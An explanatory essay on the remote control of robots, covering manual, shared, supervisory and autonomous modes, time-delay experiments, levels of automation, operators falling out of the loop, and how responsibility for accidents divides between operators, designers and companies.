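# Manual and Supervisory Control of Remote Robots: How Autonomy Changes the Operator's Responsibility

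## Manual, supervisory and autonomous control, and the kinds of responsibility

A telerobot is a robot at a distance from the person who controls or supervises it. The National Academies' *Virtual Reality* (1995) uses the term for both robotic arms and vehicles. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, interprets the Greek prefix *tele* as any barrier that keeps a person from reaching the work directly. The barrier may be the distance to a spacecraft, the radiation in a sealed room or a difference of scale, so the operator and robot are sometimes in the same room.

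Raymond Goertz laid the foundations of the field in the 1940s and 1950s, when he built machines for handling radioactive material from behind shielded walls. The first had an array of on-off switches for its motors and gave the operator no feel for the work. Goertz then linked pairs of arms through gears and cables, so that the far arm copied the movements of the operator's hand. Today police officers use telerobots to disarm explosives, surgeons operate through them, and NASA runs rovers on Mars. The Mars operators set the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to get there, so they no longer steer as the operators of Goertz's machines did.

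According to slides from the space-systems workshop GSAW (2013), the psychologist James Reason argued in 1990 that automation moves human error from the operator to the designer, the maintenance staff and the supervisor, rather than removing it. If Reason is right, responsibility for accidents ought to move as well when robots take over more of the steering. Whether it does depends on what the operator still controls and on what one means by responsibility.

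### Four ways to pick up a container

Suppose a sealed container stands on the floor of a contaminated storeroom. A robot arm with a gripper and a camera is beside it. The operator sits at a monitor and joystick on the other side of a thick wall.

In manual control the operator steers every movement of the arm. Niemeyer and colleagues give a common way of coupling the operator's handle to the arm:

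x_target = μ · x_handle + x_offset

Here x_handle is the position of the handle, x_target is the position the gripper should reach, and μ is a scale factor. If μ is 0.5, moving the hand ten centimetres moves the gripper five. The offset allows the handle and gripper to start in different places. It also lets the operator disconnect the two, move the handle back to a comfortable position and reconnect them, much like lifting a computer mouse to reposition it.

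A controller at the arm drives the motors until the gripper reaches its target, so even manual control contains a small automatic loop. The operator closes the larger loop around the task, for example by seeing that the gripper is too far to the left, moving it to the right and looking again. The link continuously carries position or speed commands to the arm and brings back pictures and, in some systems, forces that the operator feels in the handle. According to the patent *Telerobot control system*, planning in this mode takes place in the operator's mind, so no plan is sent over the link.

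In shared control, the operator and the robot contribute to the same movement at the same time. The operator might guide the gripper towards the container while software keeps it level. Once the gripper has closed, the software might maintain the grasp while the operator steers. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, describes the typical split, in which the person makes the deliberate choices and the robot supplies the quick reactions. The operator still sends commands continuously, but the resulting movement is no longer simply the one they ordered. The software can also work on the operator's side of the link. A "virtual fixture", for example, is a guide or boundary that exists only in software, and the joystick pushes the operator's hand along it as a ruler guides a pencil. When a movement goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the operator or the software caused the error.

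Murphy distinguishes this from traded control, in which the operator and the robot take turns. For example, the operator moves the gripper to the container and hands over control, and the arm then lifts it alone.

In supervisory control, the operator enters a command such as "lift container 7 and put it on the upper shelf". The arm's computer then moves the gripper above the lid, lowers it until the wrist senses contact, closes it to a set force, and lifts. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the idea with William Ferrell in 1967. Niemeyer and colleagues quote Sheridan's definition, in which people give intermittent instructions to a computer "that itself closes an autonomous control loop" through artificial sensors and effectors, and continually receive information from it. The computer makes the corrections that the operator makes by eye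 and hand in manual control.

Supervisory control also changes the information that operator and robot exchange. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the operator sends goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The robot reports accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and sends raw sensor data when the operator asks for it. The operator therefore works largely from the robot's summary of events. If the software mistakes the container's rim for its handle, the summary may still read "grip complete".

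Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, depicts supervisory control as two loops. The slow loop runs through the operator and a computer that interacts with people, while the fast loop runs through a second computer that deals with the task. Any delay or bandwidth limit lies in the link between the two computers. The fast loop does not cross this link, which first made supervisory control attractive for work under time delay.

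In autonomous operation, the robot performs the task and no operator is expected to monitor it or intervene. A person may still start it, as in NASA's example of the command "replace the electronics module", after which the robot plans, executes and monitors the work by itself. That person sends one order and may get one report back. In the store, the operator could give the order and go home. Murphy holds that a person is always involved, if only to set the objective, so even here someone chose the task and someone decided that the robot was fit to do it alone.

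Authors define "supervisory control" differently. Murphy uses it for the whole range from manual control of an unseen robot to full autonomy. Niemeyer and colleagues place it at one end of a spectrum, with manual control at the other and shared control in between, and add that real systems often combine parts of all three. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of responsibility because it marks the point where the operator stops steering and starts to watch.

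### The supervisor's five tasks

A supervisor does more than watch. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a summary page on a handbook chapter that Sheridan published in 2021, lists five tasks, usually in this order: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

Before the arm moves, the operator plans the lift by deciding which container to lift, what route to take, and what would count as trouble. Teaching means putting that plan into a form the computer can execute. If the operator enters the wrong shelf number, the arm will go to the wrong place even though it is working properly. While the arm works, the operator monitors it to check that everything goes to plan and to detect failures. Intervening means taking over control, or interrupting the robot and reprogramming it. Afterwards, the operator learns from what happened in order to plan the next lift better.

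Sheridan has also given lists of six steps. The 1984 report inserts a step between monitoring and intervening, in which the supervisor discovers that the robot has failed or has finished. A list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) puts diagnosis of problems in the same place. The extra step matters after an accident because an operator may notice at once that the arm has stopped and still not know whether the container is stuck, the gripper has broken or the camera picture has frozen. Sheridan's chapter on telerobotics explains that such faults are hard to diagnose because a broken component shows nothing abnormal while it is idle, and an abnormal reading can come from a fault well upstream of the part that displays it. Evidence that the operator was monitoring is therefore not enough to show that the operator could have known what to do.

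Supervisory control is modeled on a manager with a staff. A manager delegates more to an intelligent subordinate than to a dull one, and in the 2021 chapter Sheridan ties delegation to how far the supervisor can trust the computer to cope. The comparison does not hold when something goes wrong. A manager can share the blame with a careless subordinate, who also has duties and can lose the job. Because a robot arm has no duties, the subordinate's share of the blame must go to another person or to nobody.

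### Levels of automation, and why one number misleads

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. The ten-level scale that engineers still cite goes back to this report. It ranks how much say the computer has over a decision. Applied to the choice of where to grip the container, in the form now usual, it runs like this:

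| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the operator decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers all the possible grips |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the operator afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
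| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the operator |

The small change from level 5 to level 6 matters greatly to the operator. If the operator does nothing, the arm stays still at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. A moment of inattention that delays the work at level 5 may therefore cause an accident at level 6.

The scale covers a single decision, but lifting a container involves more than deciding. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. For example, the camera may filter its picture automatically while the operator makes every choice, or the operator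 may filter the picture while the system makes the choices.

Two versions of the arm, with each function scored from 1 to 10, can both average 5 but divide the work differently. In the first, software finds the containers in the camera image and judges which are stable enough to lift, and the operator then chooses one and steers the gripper by hand. Its scores might be 8, 8, 2 and 2. In the second, the operator studies the raw image and judges stability unaided, but the computer selects the grip and performs the lift. Its scores might be 2, 2, 8 and 8. If a cracked container breaks open in the gripper, the likely fault in the first system is in the software's analysis, and an operator who saw only the label "stable" had little chance of catching it. In the second, the operator looked at the crack and missed it. An investigator who knew only that both arms were "level 5" could not tell these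 cases apart.

Measuring autonomy by distance or time has the same defect. Murphy describes how NavLab, a self-driving vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego, covering about 98 per cent of the distance autonomously. People and vehicle traded control at places such as the interstate ramps and shared it on other stretches. Murphy calls the trip autonomous, though not fully. If the vehicle had crashed on a ramp, the 98 per cent figure would have been irrelevant to deciding who was responsible.

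Four scores still leave out some aspects of control. *The 4D LINT model of function allocation*, which proposes a way to describe vehicles, treats the location of control (local or remote) and its identity (human or computer) as separate dimensions, and adds the number of agents and change over time. A single scale from "human" to "machine" cannot show that a remote driver who steers by hand is far from the vehicle but fully in control of it. Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical, and agree with a critic that models of types and levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four functions are safest as a way to identify who had which job, because they do not predict how well a person will do it.

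### Four kinds of responsibility

Niemeyer and colleagues write that in telerobotics the person makes the high-level decisions while the robot is "responsible for their mechanical implementation". Engineers commonly use the word this way to describe an assigned function, without implying legal liability. Philosophers and lawyers also use it in other senses, four of which Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Role responsibility is the set of duties that go with a person's assigned position. Causal responsibility is the person's actual contribution to the outcome. Moral responsibility is about whether the person deserves blame or praise, and legal responsibility, or liability, is about what the law requires, such as compensation for harm.

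One accident can divide these kinds of responsibility among four parties. A technician follows a misprinted instruction and mounts the arm's camera two centimetres out of place. The arm, under supervisory control, grips a container by its rim, and the container slips and breaks a worker's foot. The operator on duty had orders to stop the arm if anything went wrong, but the fall took half a second. The shift manager had seen the same slip twice that week and told no one. Local law requires the operating company to compensate an injured worker whether or not it was at fault.

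The question "Who was responsible?" has four defensible answers in this case, depending on the kind of responsibility meant. The operator had the role responsibility but contributed almost nothing to the injury. The technician's work did contribute, but the technician had no reason to doubt the instruction and hardly deserves blame. The manager deserves blame for keeping quiet about a known danger, and also helped cause the injury, since a warning would have stopped the work. The company is liable.

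Automation widens the gap between role responsibility and causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer give three reasons. An operator may have a duty without the authority to carry it out. An operator with full authority may face a system too opaque to control. Even an operator who can override every decision may have little effect on the outcome because of chance in the machine or its surroundings. The law may nonetheless hold the operator fully responsible. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who bears the moral and legal consequences when the system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a collision.

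*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also warns that turning an active controller into a passive monitor can be a poor design choice, especially where society still holds that person responsible for the result. One reason is that people who only watch lose the awareness and skill they need to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* standard requires designers to give users meaningful tasks at every level of automation, on the ground that operators need active involvement to exercise their responsibilities and respond to emergencies. This rule makes a duty to supervise more realistic, but it would not have helped the operator in the store, who had half a second to respond.

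### Questions for each case

An accident or experiment with a telerobot becomes easier to compare with others if one puts the same five questions to it.

- Who perceived? This covers both the sensing and the interpretation, the first two of the four functions. An operator who saw a processed picture perceived only what the software passed on.
- Who decided? The answer may be an operator at the time, or a programmer who fixed the rule years earlier.
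- Who acted? In manual control the movement follows the operator's hand. In the other modes the robot may have altered the command or produced the movement itself.
- Who could have intervened in time? Having a stop button is not enough. The person needs time to notice the problem, understand it and choose a response, and the command needs time to reach the robot and take effect. If those times add up to more than the interval between the first visible sign and the harm, the power to intervene existed only on paper.
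- Whom did others hold responsible, and in which sense? An employer may dismiss an operator for neglect of duty while a court orders the manufacturer to pay, and the two decisions need not conflict.

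## Remote manipulation under time delay: where supervisory control began

A radio command from Earth takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and the picture of its effect takes as long to come back. In the early 1960s, Sheridan and Ferrell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how such a delay affects a person steering a robot arm by hand. The results, and the way their operators coped with the delay, led them to supervisory control a few years later.

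### Move and wait

*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) reports an experiment in which people grasped a small block with an arm that could move in only two directions, under a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. Completion times grew with the delay, but regularly enough that under certain conditions Sheridan and Ferrell could predict them from measurements that did not depend on the delay.

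Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the same method without instruction in both simple and complex tasks. They moved the arm a short way, stopped, and waited for the picture to catch up before moving again. This "move-and-wait" method avoids the overshoot that continuous steering can cause. Under a three-second delay, someone steering continuously sees the gripper to the left of the block, pushes right, still sees it to the left, and keeps pushing until it is far past. In move-and-wait, each move is "open-loop", meaning that the operator makes it without seeing its result, but the wait afterwards allows a correction based on where the gripper really is.

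Ferrell's arm was rudimentary, so Black repeated the test in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970) with an arm that could move and turn its gripper in every direction. To create the delay, one machine recorded the camera's picture on videotape and a second machine played it back. The tape ran at 7.5 inches a second and took 3.5 seconds to travel the 26.25 inches between them. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They did each task at two scales, with and without the delay. Black drapes hid the arm and white noise covered the sound of its motors, so the subjects had only the camera's picture to guide them.

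All three adopted move-and-wait without being taught it. Three is a small sample, but everyone in Black's preliminary trials had done the same. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports the same strategy in a later path-following experiment with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, where the experimenters had to impose a time limit and a set pace to suppress it.

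The delay slowed precise work the most. Carrying a block across the table took a few large moves, while lining it up took many small ones, with a wait after each. Waiting also caused errors, because Black's subjects had to hold the control handle still for 3.5 seconds at a time and even their breathing could make it drift. The arm gave them no force feedback, so they sometimes pressed the gripper hard against the table without noticing and then could not move it sideways.

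Since each wait costs one delay, completion time grows in a straight line with the number of waits. In its simplest form the relation is

T = T₀ + N · d

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits and d is the round-trip delay. Suppose that grasping a container takes ten corrective moves of 2 seconds each. Without delay the job takes 20 seconds. With a 3-second delay it takes 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 seconds, and the operator spends most of that time watching a still picture.

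If the operator instead sends one command, "grasp the container", a computer beside the arm can make the same ten corrections using its own sensors. The corrections no longer cross the link, so the job includes the delay only about once and takes 23 seconds. The table extends the example to the Moon, using the 2.6-second delay that Ferrell and Sheridan gave in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (IEEE Spectrum, 1967), and to Mars at its closest, where a radio signal takes about 3 minutes each way.

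| Round-trip delay | Ten moves, each with a wait | One command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2.6 seconds (Moon) | 46 seconds | about 23 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 50 seconds | 23 seconds |
| About 6 minutes (Mars) | about 1 hour | just over 6 minutes |

These figures assume that the computer works as fast as the person, and they leave out the time needed to prepare the command. At a 3-second delay, an operator who needs more than 27 seconds to prepare the command would finish sooner by steering by hand. On Mars, the same operator could spend more than 50 minutes preparing it and still finish sooner than by hand.

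### A computer at the far end

Ferrell and Sheridan concluded in IEEE Spectrum that, since a delay followed every open-loop move, each command should cover more of the task. They proposed doing this through supervisory control, because a robot that could handle every contingency alone was a distant hope in 1967. The operator would give the remote computer one subgoal after another, adjust its settings and, if necessary, steer the arm directly. The computer beside the operator would use a model of the arm to show a command's likely result immediately.

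The subgoals also greatly reduce computation, as an example from their colleague D. Whitney shows. A gripper has to move block A to a new place on a flat surface divided into a 10 × 10 grid, and block B is in the way. The gripper can be on any of 100 squares, open or closed, which makes 200 states, and each block can be on any of 100 squares. A computer that plans the whole job at once has to consider 200 × 100 × 100 = 2 million combinations. If the operator first orders "move B aside" and then "move A", each search involves the gripper and only one block, or 200 × 100 = 20,000 combinations. By recognizing that B has to move first, the operator cuts each search to a hundredth of the original size. But the computer will also plan an efficient way to reach a bad subgoal, so the result still depends on the operator's choice of subgoals.

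Another MIT student, S. G. McCandlish, tested the idea on a simulated arm. Operators had to move a block from one hole to another using as few commands as possible, and could call up subroutines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. The subroutines eventually reduced the total number of commands, but not at first, and the operators did worse on the part they still had to do by hand. Ferrell and Sheridan thought the operators had used the subroutines to make the task easier rather than to improve their score.

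The screen went blank while a subroutine ran. When the subroutines had bugs, operators often called the picture back to check that the system was still working. Over a real link to the Moon, each check would have added a round-trip delay, so unreliable automation would have saved less time.

### Why a delayed force is worse than a delayed picture

An operator can wait for a delayed picture, but delayed force feedback is harder to deal with because it pushes on the same hand that steers the arm. If the gripper meets a wall, the handle offers no resistance at first, so the operator keeps pushing. When the force arrives, it throws the hand back, the arm follows, and the gripper leaves the wall. The handle keeps pushing back for a while because the forces reaching it are old. Then the resistance vanishes and the hand lurches forward again.

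A simple model explains why these swings can grow. Let x be the distance of the handle from the point where the operator's push and the resistance of a springy surface balance. The returning force drives the handle towards that point at a speed proportional to x as it was d seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − d)

Here k measures the strength of the feedback. Without delay, x shrinks to zero for any positive k, but with a delay d it does so only if k · d is less than π/2. Above that limit, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next error, and the swings grow. The limit on k is about 0.5 per second for a delay of 3 seconds and about 78 per second for a delay of 20 milliseconds. The designer can restore stability by weakening the feedback, but then the operator hardly feels the wall.

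Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment show that continuous force feedback to the controlling hand does not work over a delayed link. He suggests feeding back only unexpected or large forces, and only briefly. While the force is being fed back, the system would reduce or cut off commands to the arm, then return the handle to its previous position.

Niemeyer and colleagues describe two German space robots on opposite sides of the delay limit for force feedback. ROTEX, which flew on the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 1993, had a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds. Its designers left force feedback out of the control loop and relied on sensors at the arm and displays that predicted its movement. ROKVISS, an arm mounted outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010, had a direct radio link to the ground with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its operators on Earth could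 feel what the arm touched.

### Supervisory control without delay

Cabled undersea vehicles have almost no delay, so the original argument for supervisory control does not apply to them. But in the 1970s, human divers worked about four times as fast as the vehicles' robot arms. *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 report of Brooks's MIT master's thesis, tested whether a computer could help close the gap.

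The thesis compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control. In two of them, called master–slave control, the operator moved a handle shaped like the robot arm and the arm copied it, with or without force feedback. In the other two, the operator set the speed of the movement with a joystick or switches. The subjects were two beginners, four trained operators and Brooks himself, who had more than 200 hours of practice. They watched the work through one or two cameras. The experiment had 680 runs over six tasks, all without delay.

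| Task | Manual modes slower than supervisory control |
|---|---|
| Fetch a tool, return a tool, remove a nut | All except master–slave with force feedback |
| Sort samples into buckets, dig | Joystick and switches only |
| Open or close a valve, one camera | All four |
| Open or close a valve, two cameras | Only the more complex modes |

Brooks and Sheridan concluded that, even under the best conditions, supervisory control can improve on every form of manual control except master–slave with force feedback. The table supports this overall, but not for every task. Picking up loose blocks and scooping up soil hardly require a sense of force, so an operator using a master–slave handle was faster than the computer even without force feedback. With a single camera, however, supervisory control was faster on the valve task than even the best manual mode.

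Some of these results rest on little evidence. Only one person did the valve and digging tasks, and it must have been Brooks, since he did all six tasks. For the nut and valve tasks, he calculated the supervised times instead of running separate trials. He added the time an operator took to bring the arm to the nut or valve by hand to the fixed time the computer took for the rest. Beginners gained more from the computer than trained operators did, which suggests that part of its value was in replacing practice.

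Brooks and Sheridan argued that a delay could only make manual control look worse compared with supervisory control. That is likely, although a delay would also slow the part of the supervised task in which the operator still steers.

### How the errors change

Supervisory control also generally reduced errors. In the digging task, the supervised runs had no collisions. The difference from master–slave control with force feedback was small, and in the tool-fetching task it was probably within the range of chance.

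The sorting task produced a new kind of error. The operator steered the gripper to each of thirteen blocks, then pressed a button to send the block to the bucket for its size. Operators occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the arm smoothly delivered the block to the wrong bucket. A slip of the hand in manual control spoils a movement, but here it changed the movement's goal.

Other errors can be in the program long before anyone uses it. The thesis includes a routine for opening a valve. The arm gives the valve a half-turn and measures the resistance. If the resistance is low, the arm lets go and turns the valve again. If the resistance is above a set limit, the computer treats the valve as open and displays "VALVE OPEN". But a valve that jams halfway also resists. The operator would see the same message and might act on it, because whoever wrote the rule had not allowed for a jam.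 The routine for fitting a bolt is more thorough, with separate tests for a crossed thread, a thread that has not caught and a finished job.

A predictive display carries a similar risk. Sheridan describes one that draws a stick figure of the arm over the delayed video. The operator can see at once where a command should take the arm, and so can make a longer move before stopping. If the computer's model is wrong, the stick figure will be too, and the error can grow larger over the longer move.

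Late detection matters more for the same reason. With a 3-second delay, an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 30 centimetres after the first sign of trouble before a stop command can take effect, even if the operator reacts instantly. With move-and-wait, the arm would usually have stopped by itself after a short move. Under supervisory control it carries on, so it needs a way to stop without the operator. The system in the thesis measured the force on every joint. When a force exceeded a set limit, the arm backed away and a beeper alerted the operator, so whoever set the limit had already made part of the decision to intervene.

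The operator could also take over by pulling on the control handle. After a period of computer control, a master–slave handle is rarely in the same position as the arm, and the arm would jump if the system connected them directly. The software therefore preserved the mismatch at the moment of handover and removed it gradually. Until it was gone, a movement of the hand could send the gripper in an unexpected direction. This is tolerable if the operator only wants to back away, but dangerous in an emergency that requires precise movement. An operator who struck a pipe in those seconds might have made a hand movement that would normally have been correct.

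*Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980), a study for the US Navy, listed the duties that computer assistance adds to the operator's work: putting commands in order, choosing among automatic functions, tracking the current mode, following the progress of each routine and being ready to resume control. High-level commands helped most when the job had separate steps with simple paths, or when visibility was poor. Limited evidence suggested that assisted control could be worse than manual control when communication with the computer was awkward. An investigator who blames an operator for choosing the wrong mode should therefore also look at how the designer laid out the controls.

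### The Mars rovers

The speed of light sets the delay to Mars, so better equipment cannot shorten it. Niemeyer and colleagues say this delay is why NASA's operators set goals for the Mars rovers instead of steering them.

Even when Mars is closest, the newest picture on an operator's screen is about three minutes old, and a command to stop takes about another three minutes to arrive. If a wheel starts to slide towards a ditch, no one on Earth can react in time to prevent the fall. The people who chose the route, and those who decided before the drive which sensor readings would make the rover stop, could have prevented it.

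Manual control remains practical where the link is fast and the work is irregular. The pilot of a cabled undersea vehicle can pick up scattered samples by hand because the arm responds almost at once, and describing each sample to a computer might take longer than grasping it. Even for a cabled vehicle, Brooks and Sheridan wanted it to be able to continue, stop or return to the surface by itself if the picture or the link failed. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. At a depth of three kilometres the round trip takes about 4 seconds, longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return.

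## A nuclear-handling telerobot tested at different levels of automation

Brooks's experiments measured how much time a working computer can save. In *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) also measured what happens when the automation fails. They had students operate a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear material, at five levels of automation. The automation sometimes failed, and the students had to carry on by hand.

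Besides performance, the researchers measured situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on in a task, what it means and what will happen next. They used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and questions the operator. In the storeroom from the first section, the experimenter might ask where the gripper is, whether it is holding anything and which container the arm will lift next. The more answers match the simulation, the higher the score.

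The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It measures perceived workload, which can differ from actual workload.

### Normal operation and failure

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the one with the nuclear-handling telerobot, that compared different degrees of automation ("DOA"). The meta-analysis put all the results on a common scale, a rank correlation, which compares the scores for each pair of automation levels. The correlation is +1 if the more automated level always scores higher and −1 if it always scores lower.

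| Measure | Nuclear-handling telerobot | Average across experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.32 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | −0.78 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.63 | −0.29 |

In normal operation, more automation was associated with somewhat better performance and clearly lower perceived workload. After a failure, students who had worked with more automation tended to do worse by hand. Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The meta-analysis covered awareness before the failure, so operators with more automation already had a poorer understanding of the task while everything still seemed to be going well.

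These correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so a figure of −0.41 could correspond to a delay of two seconds or two minutes. The timing of the effects matters to an employer because the lighter workload is noticeable on every shift, while the loss of awareness stays hidden until the automation fails.

### How an operator falls out of the loop

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained this pattern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before the telerobot experiment. She drew mainly on chemical plants and similar industries, where operators watched an automatic process and took over when it went wrong, but her argument applies almost unchanged to a robot arm.

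The operator first loses manual skill, which fades without use, especially the sense of how much to do and when. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After months of monitoring, a former expert may perform like a beginner when taking over manual control. If the arm then moves oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the arm is faulty or their own steering is clumsy.

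Bainbridge also cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants often made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

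Operators who pay less attention have a poorer picture of the situation. Those who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides the readings, they built up predictions and half-made decisions that they could use later. Someone who has only been monitoring and must act immediately lacks most of this.

Diagnosis is then slow because it depends on that picture and on knowledge the operator has rarely used. The automation can also hide the fault. If the storeroom arm's gripper is gradually losing its hold, the controller may compensate by driving the motor harder. The operator sees a steady grip until the motor reaches its limit and the container falls. An operator squeezing the gripper by hand might have noticed minutes earlier that it needed more and more force.

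### The hardest tasks are left over

Bainbridge's main argument is that a designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be specified in advance, and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Automating the easy parts can also make the difficult parts harder, because the easy parts kept the operator practised and informed. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary work.

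A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions as they happen. The operator can judge whether a result looks acceptable, but cannot follow every step in time. Bainbridge writes, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." The company cannot save money by hiring an unskilled monitor, either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), restating the argument, explains that such a person would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover.

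Operators may feel this themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This may have been the only practice the operators got, though management could have treated it as disobedience. Bainbridge recommends similar practice, with a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or training on a simulator if that is impossible.

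For responsibility, Bainbridge's most useful distinction is between fast and slow failures. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down. If it fails within seconds and without warning, only an automatic response will work. Where no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the process. On this view, designers remain responsible for dealing with a half-second failure even if they assign that task to the operator, as they did in the storeroom example in the first section.

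### Would less automation or a better display help?

Bainbridge described a choice between running a process and watching it. Endsley and other researchers replied that the robot could do only part of the work, which would keep the operator involved and should leave them aware enough to take over. Designers could also improve the display so that even a person who mostly watches can see what the automation is doing.

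A second telerobot experiment supports the first half of this reply. In *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, 36 participants moved a simulated robot arm to a target in space. Automation recommended camera views and controlled the arm's path, to varying degrees. In some runs the path control failed, and in others the hazard-avoidance system failed. More automation again improved performance and lowered workload while it was reliable, but had severe consequences when it failed. The paper recommends a medium stage of automation, which helps enough in routine work and avoids the worst outcomes in a failure.

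Whether a medium level of automation is best in a particular workplace depends on how often the automation fails and how serious the consequences are. Suppose full automation saves 20 seconds per lift compared with a medium level, but each failure loses three more hours of work. Those three hours equal the time saved on 540 lifts, so full automation saves time overall if it fails less than once in 540 lifts. If a failure can injure someone, comparing only time leaves out the most important consideration.

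In the meta-analysis, performance after a failure tended to get worse with each increase in automation, and there was no threshold below which automation was harmless, so the results don't support the idea of a safe middle level. Of the four functions described in the first section, the step that mattered most was from automating the analysis of information to automating the selection of an action. In the six experiments that spanned this step, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with the average of −0.34. Choosing an action seems to make people keep track of the situation in a way that approving or watching one does not. Advising a designer to use "medium" automation is therefore too vague. An arm that finds the containers and marks the unstable ones, but leaves the operator to choose which to lift, is probably safer in a failure than one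 that makes the choice and lets the operator do some of the steering.

There is much less evidence on displays. The meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display made a difference, but with so few experiments it could easily have missed an effect. Bainbridge argued that a display can show the operator the range in which a reading should lie, but an operator who expects no failure will not look at it. A computer programmed with the correct range could check the reading and sound the alarm itself. A better display is more likely to help after the alarm, when the operator is looking at it and needs to understand the fault quickly.

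### A construction robot in 2026

These experiments used simulated robots, but in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a real two-armed robot on a mock building façade in a laboratory. The robot drilled holes in concrete, placed brackets and fastened screws. Ten beginners operated it through a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers, with ten recorded attempts at each task in each of two modes.

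In teleoperation, the operators steered everything by hand. In the semi-autonomous mode, the operator and the robot split the steps of each task between them. For drilling, the operator chose the target, brought the drill near it and withdrew it afterwards, while the robot lined up the drill and made the hole. In the third mode, a fixed program did each task 100 times without an operator.

| Task | Teleoperation | Semi-autonomous | Automatic |
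|---|---|---|---|
| Drill a hole | 53%, 93 seconds | 82%, 39 seconds | 96%, 15 seconds |
| Place a bracket | 4%, 199 seconds | 81%, 74 seconds | 97%, 41 seconds |
| Fasten a screw | 3%, 231 seconds | 68%, 110 seconds | 93%, 58 seconds |

The percentages are success rates, and the times are averages over successful attempts only, so the teleoperation times are based on four attempts for brackets and three for screws. Both tasks required the operator to turn the arm round to reach parts on the far side of the concrete plate, which beginners found nearly impossible in teleoperation. The standard for success in drilling was generous. Any measurable hole counted as long as the drill did not jam or trigger a safety stop and the attempt did not run out of time. The average successful hole in teleoperation was 36 millimetres off its mark and tilted by 15 degrees.

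The automatic mode did best in every comparison when the lighting was good and the camera had a clear view. Chen and colleagues then tested the drilling task under worse conditions. With a quarter of the target area hidden, the automatic mode still succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, against 81 per cent for the semi-autonomous mode. With half of it hidden, the figures were 56 and 77 per cent, and with three quarters hidden, 33 and 73 per cent. The semi-autonomous mode also did better in dim light and when other objects were moving, because its operators could look again, correct the position and restart a step, while the automatic program only followed its rules.

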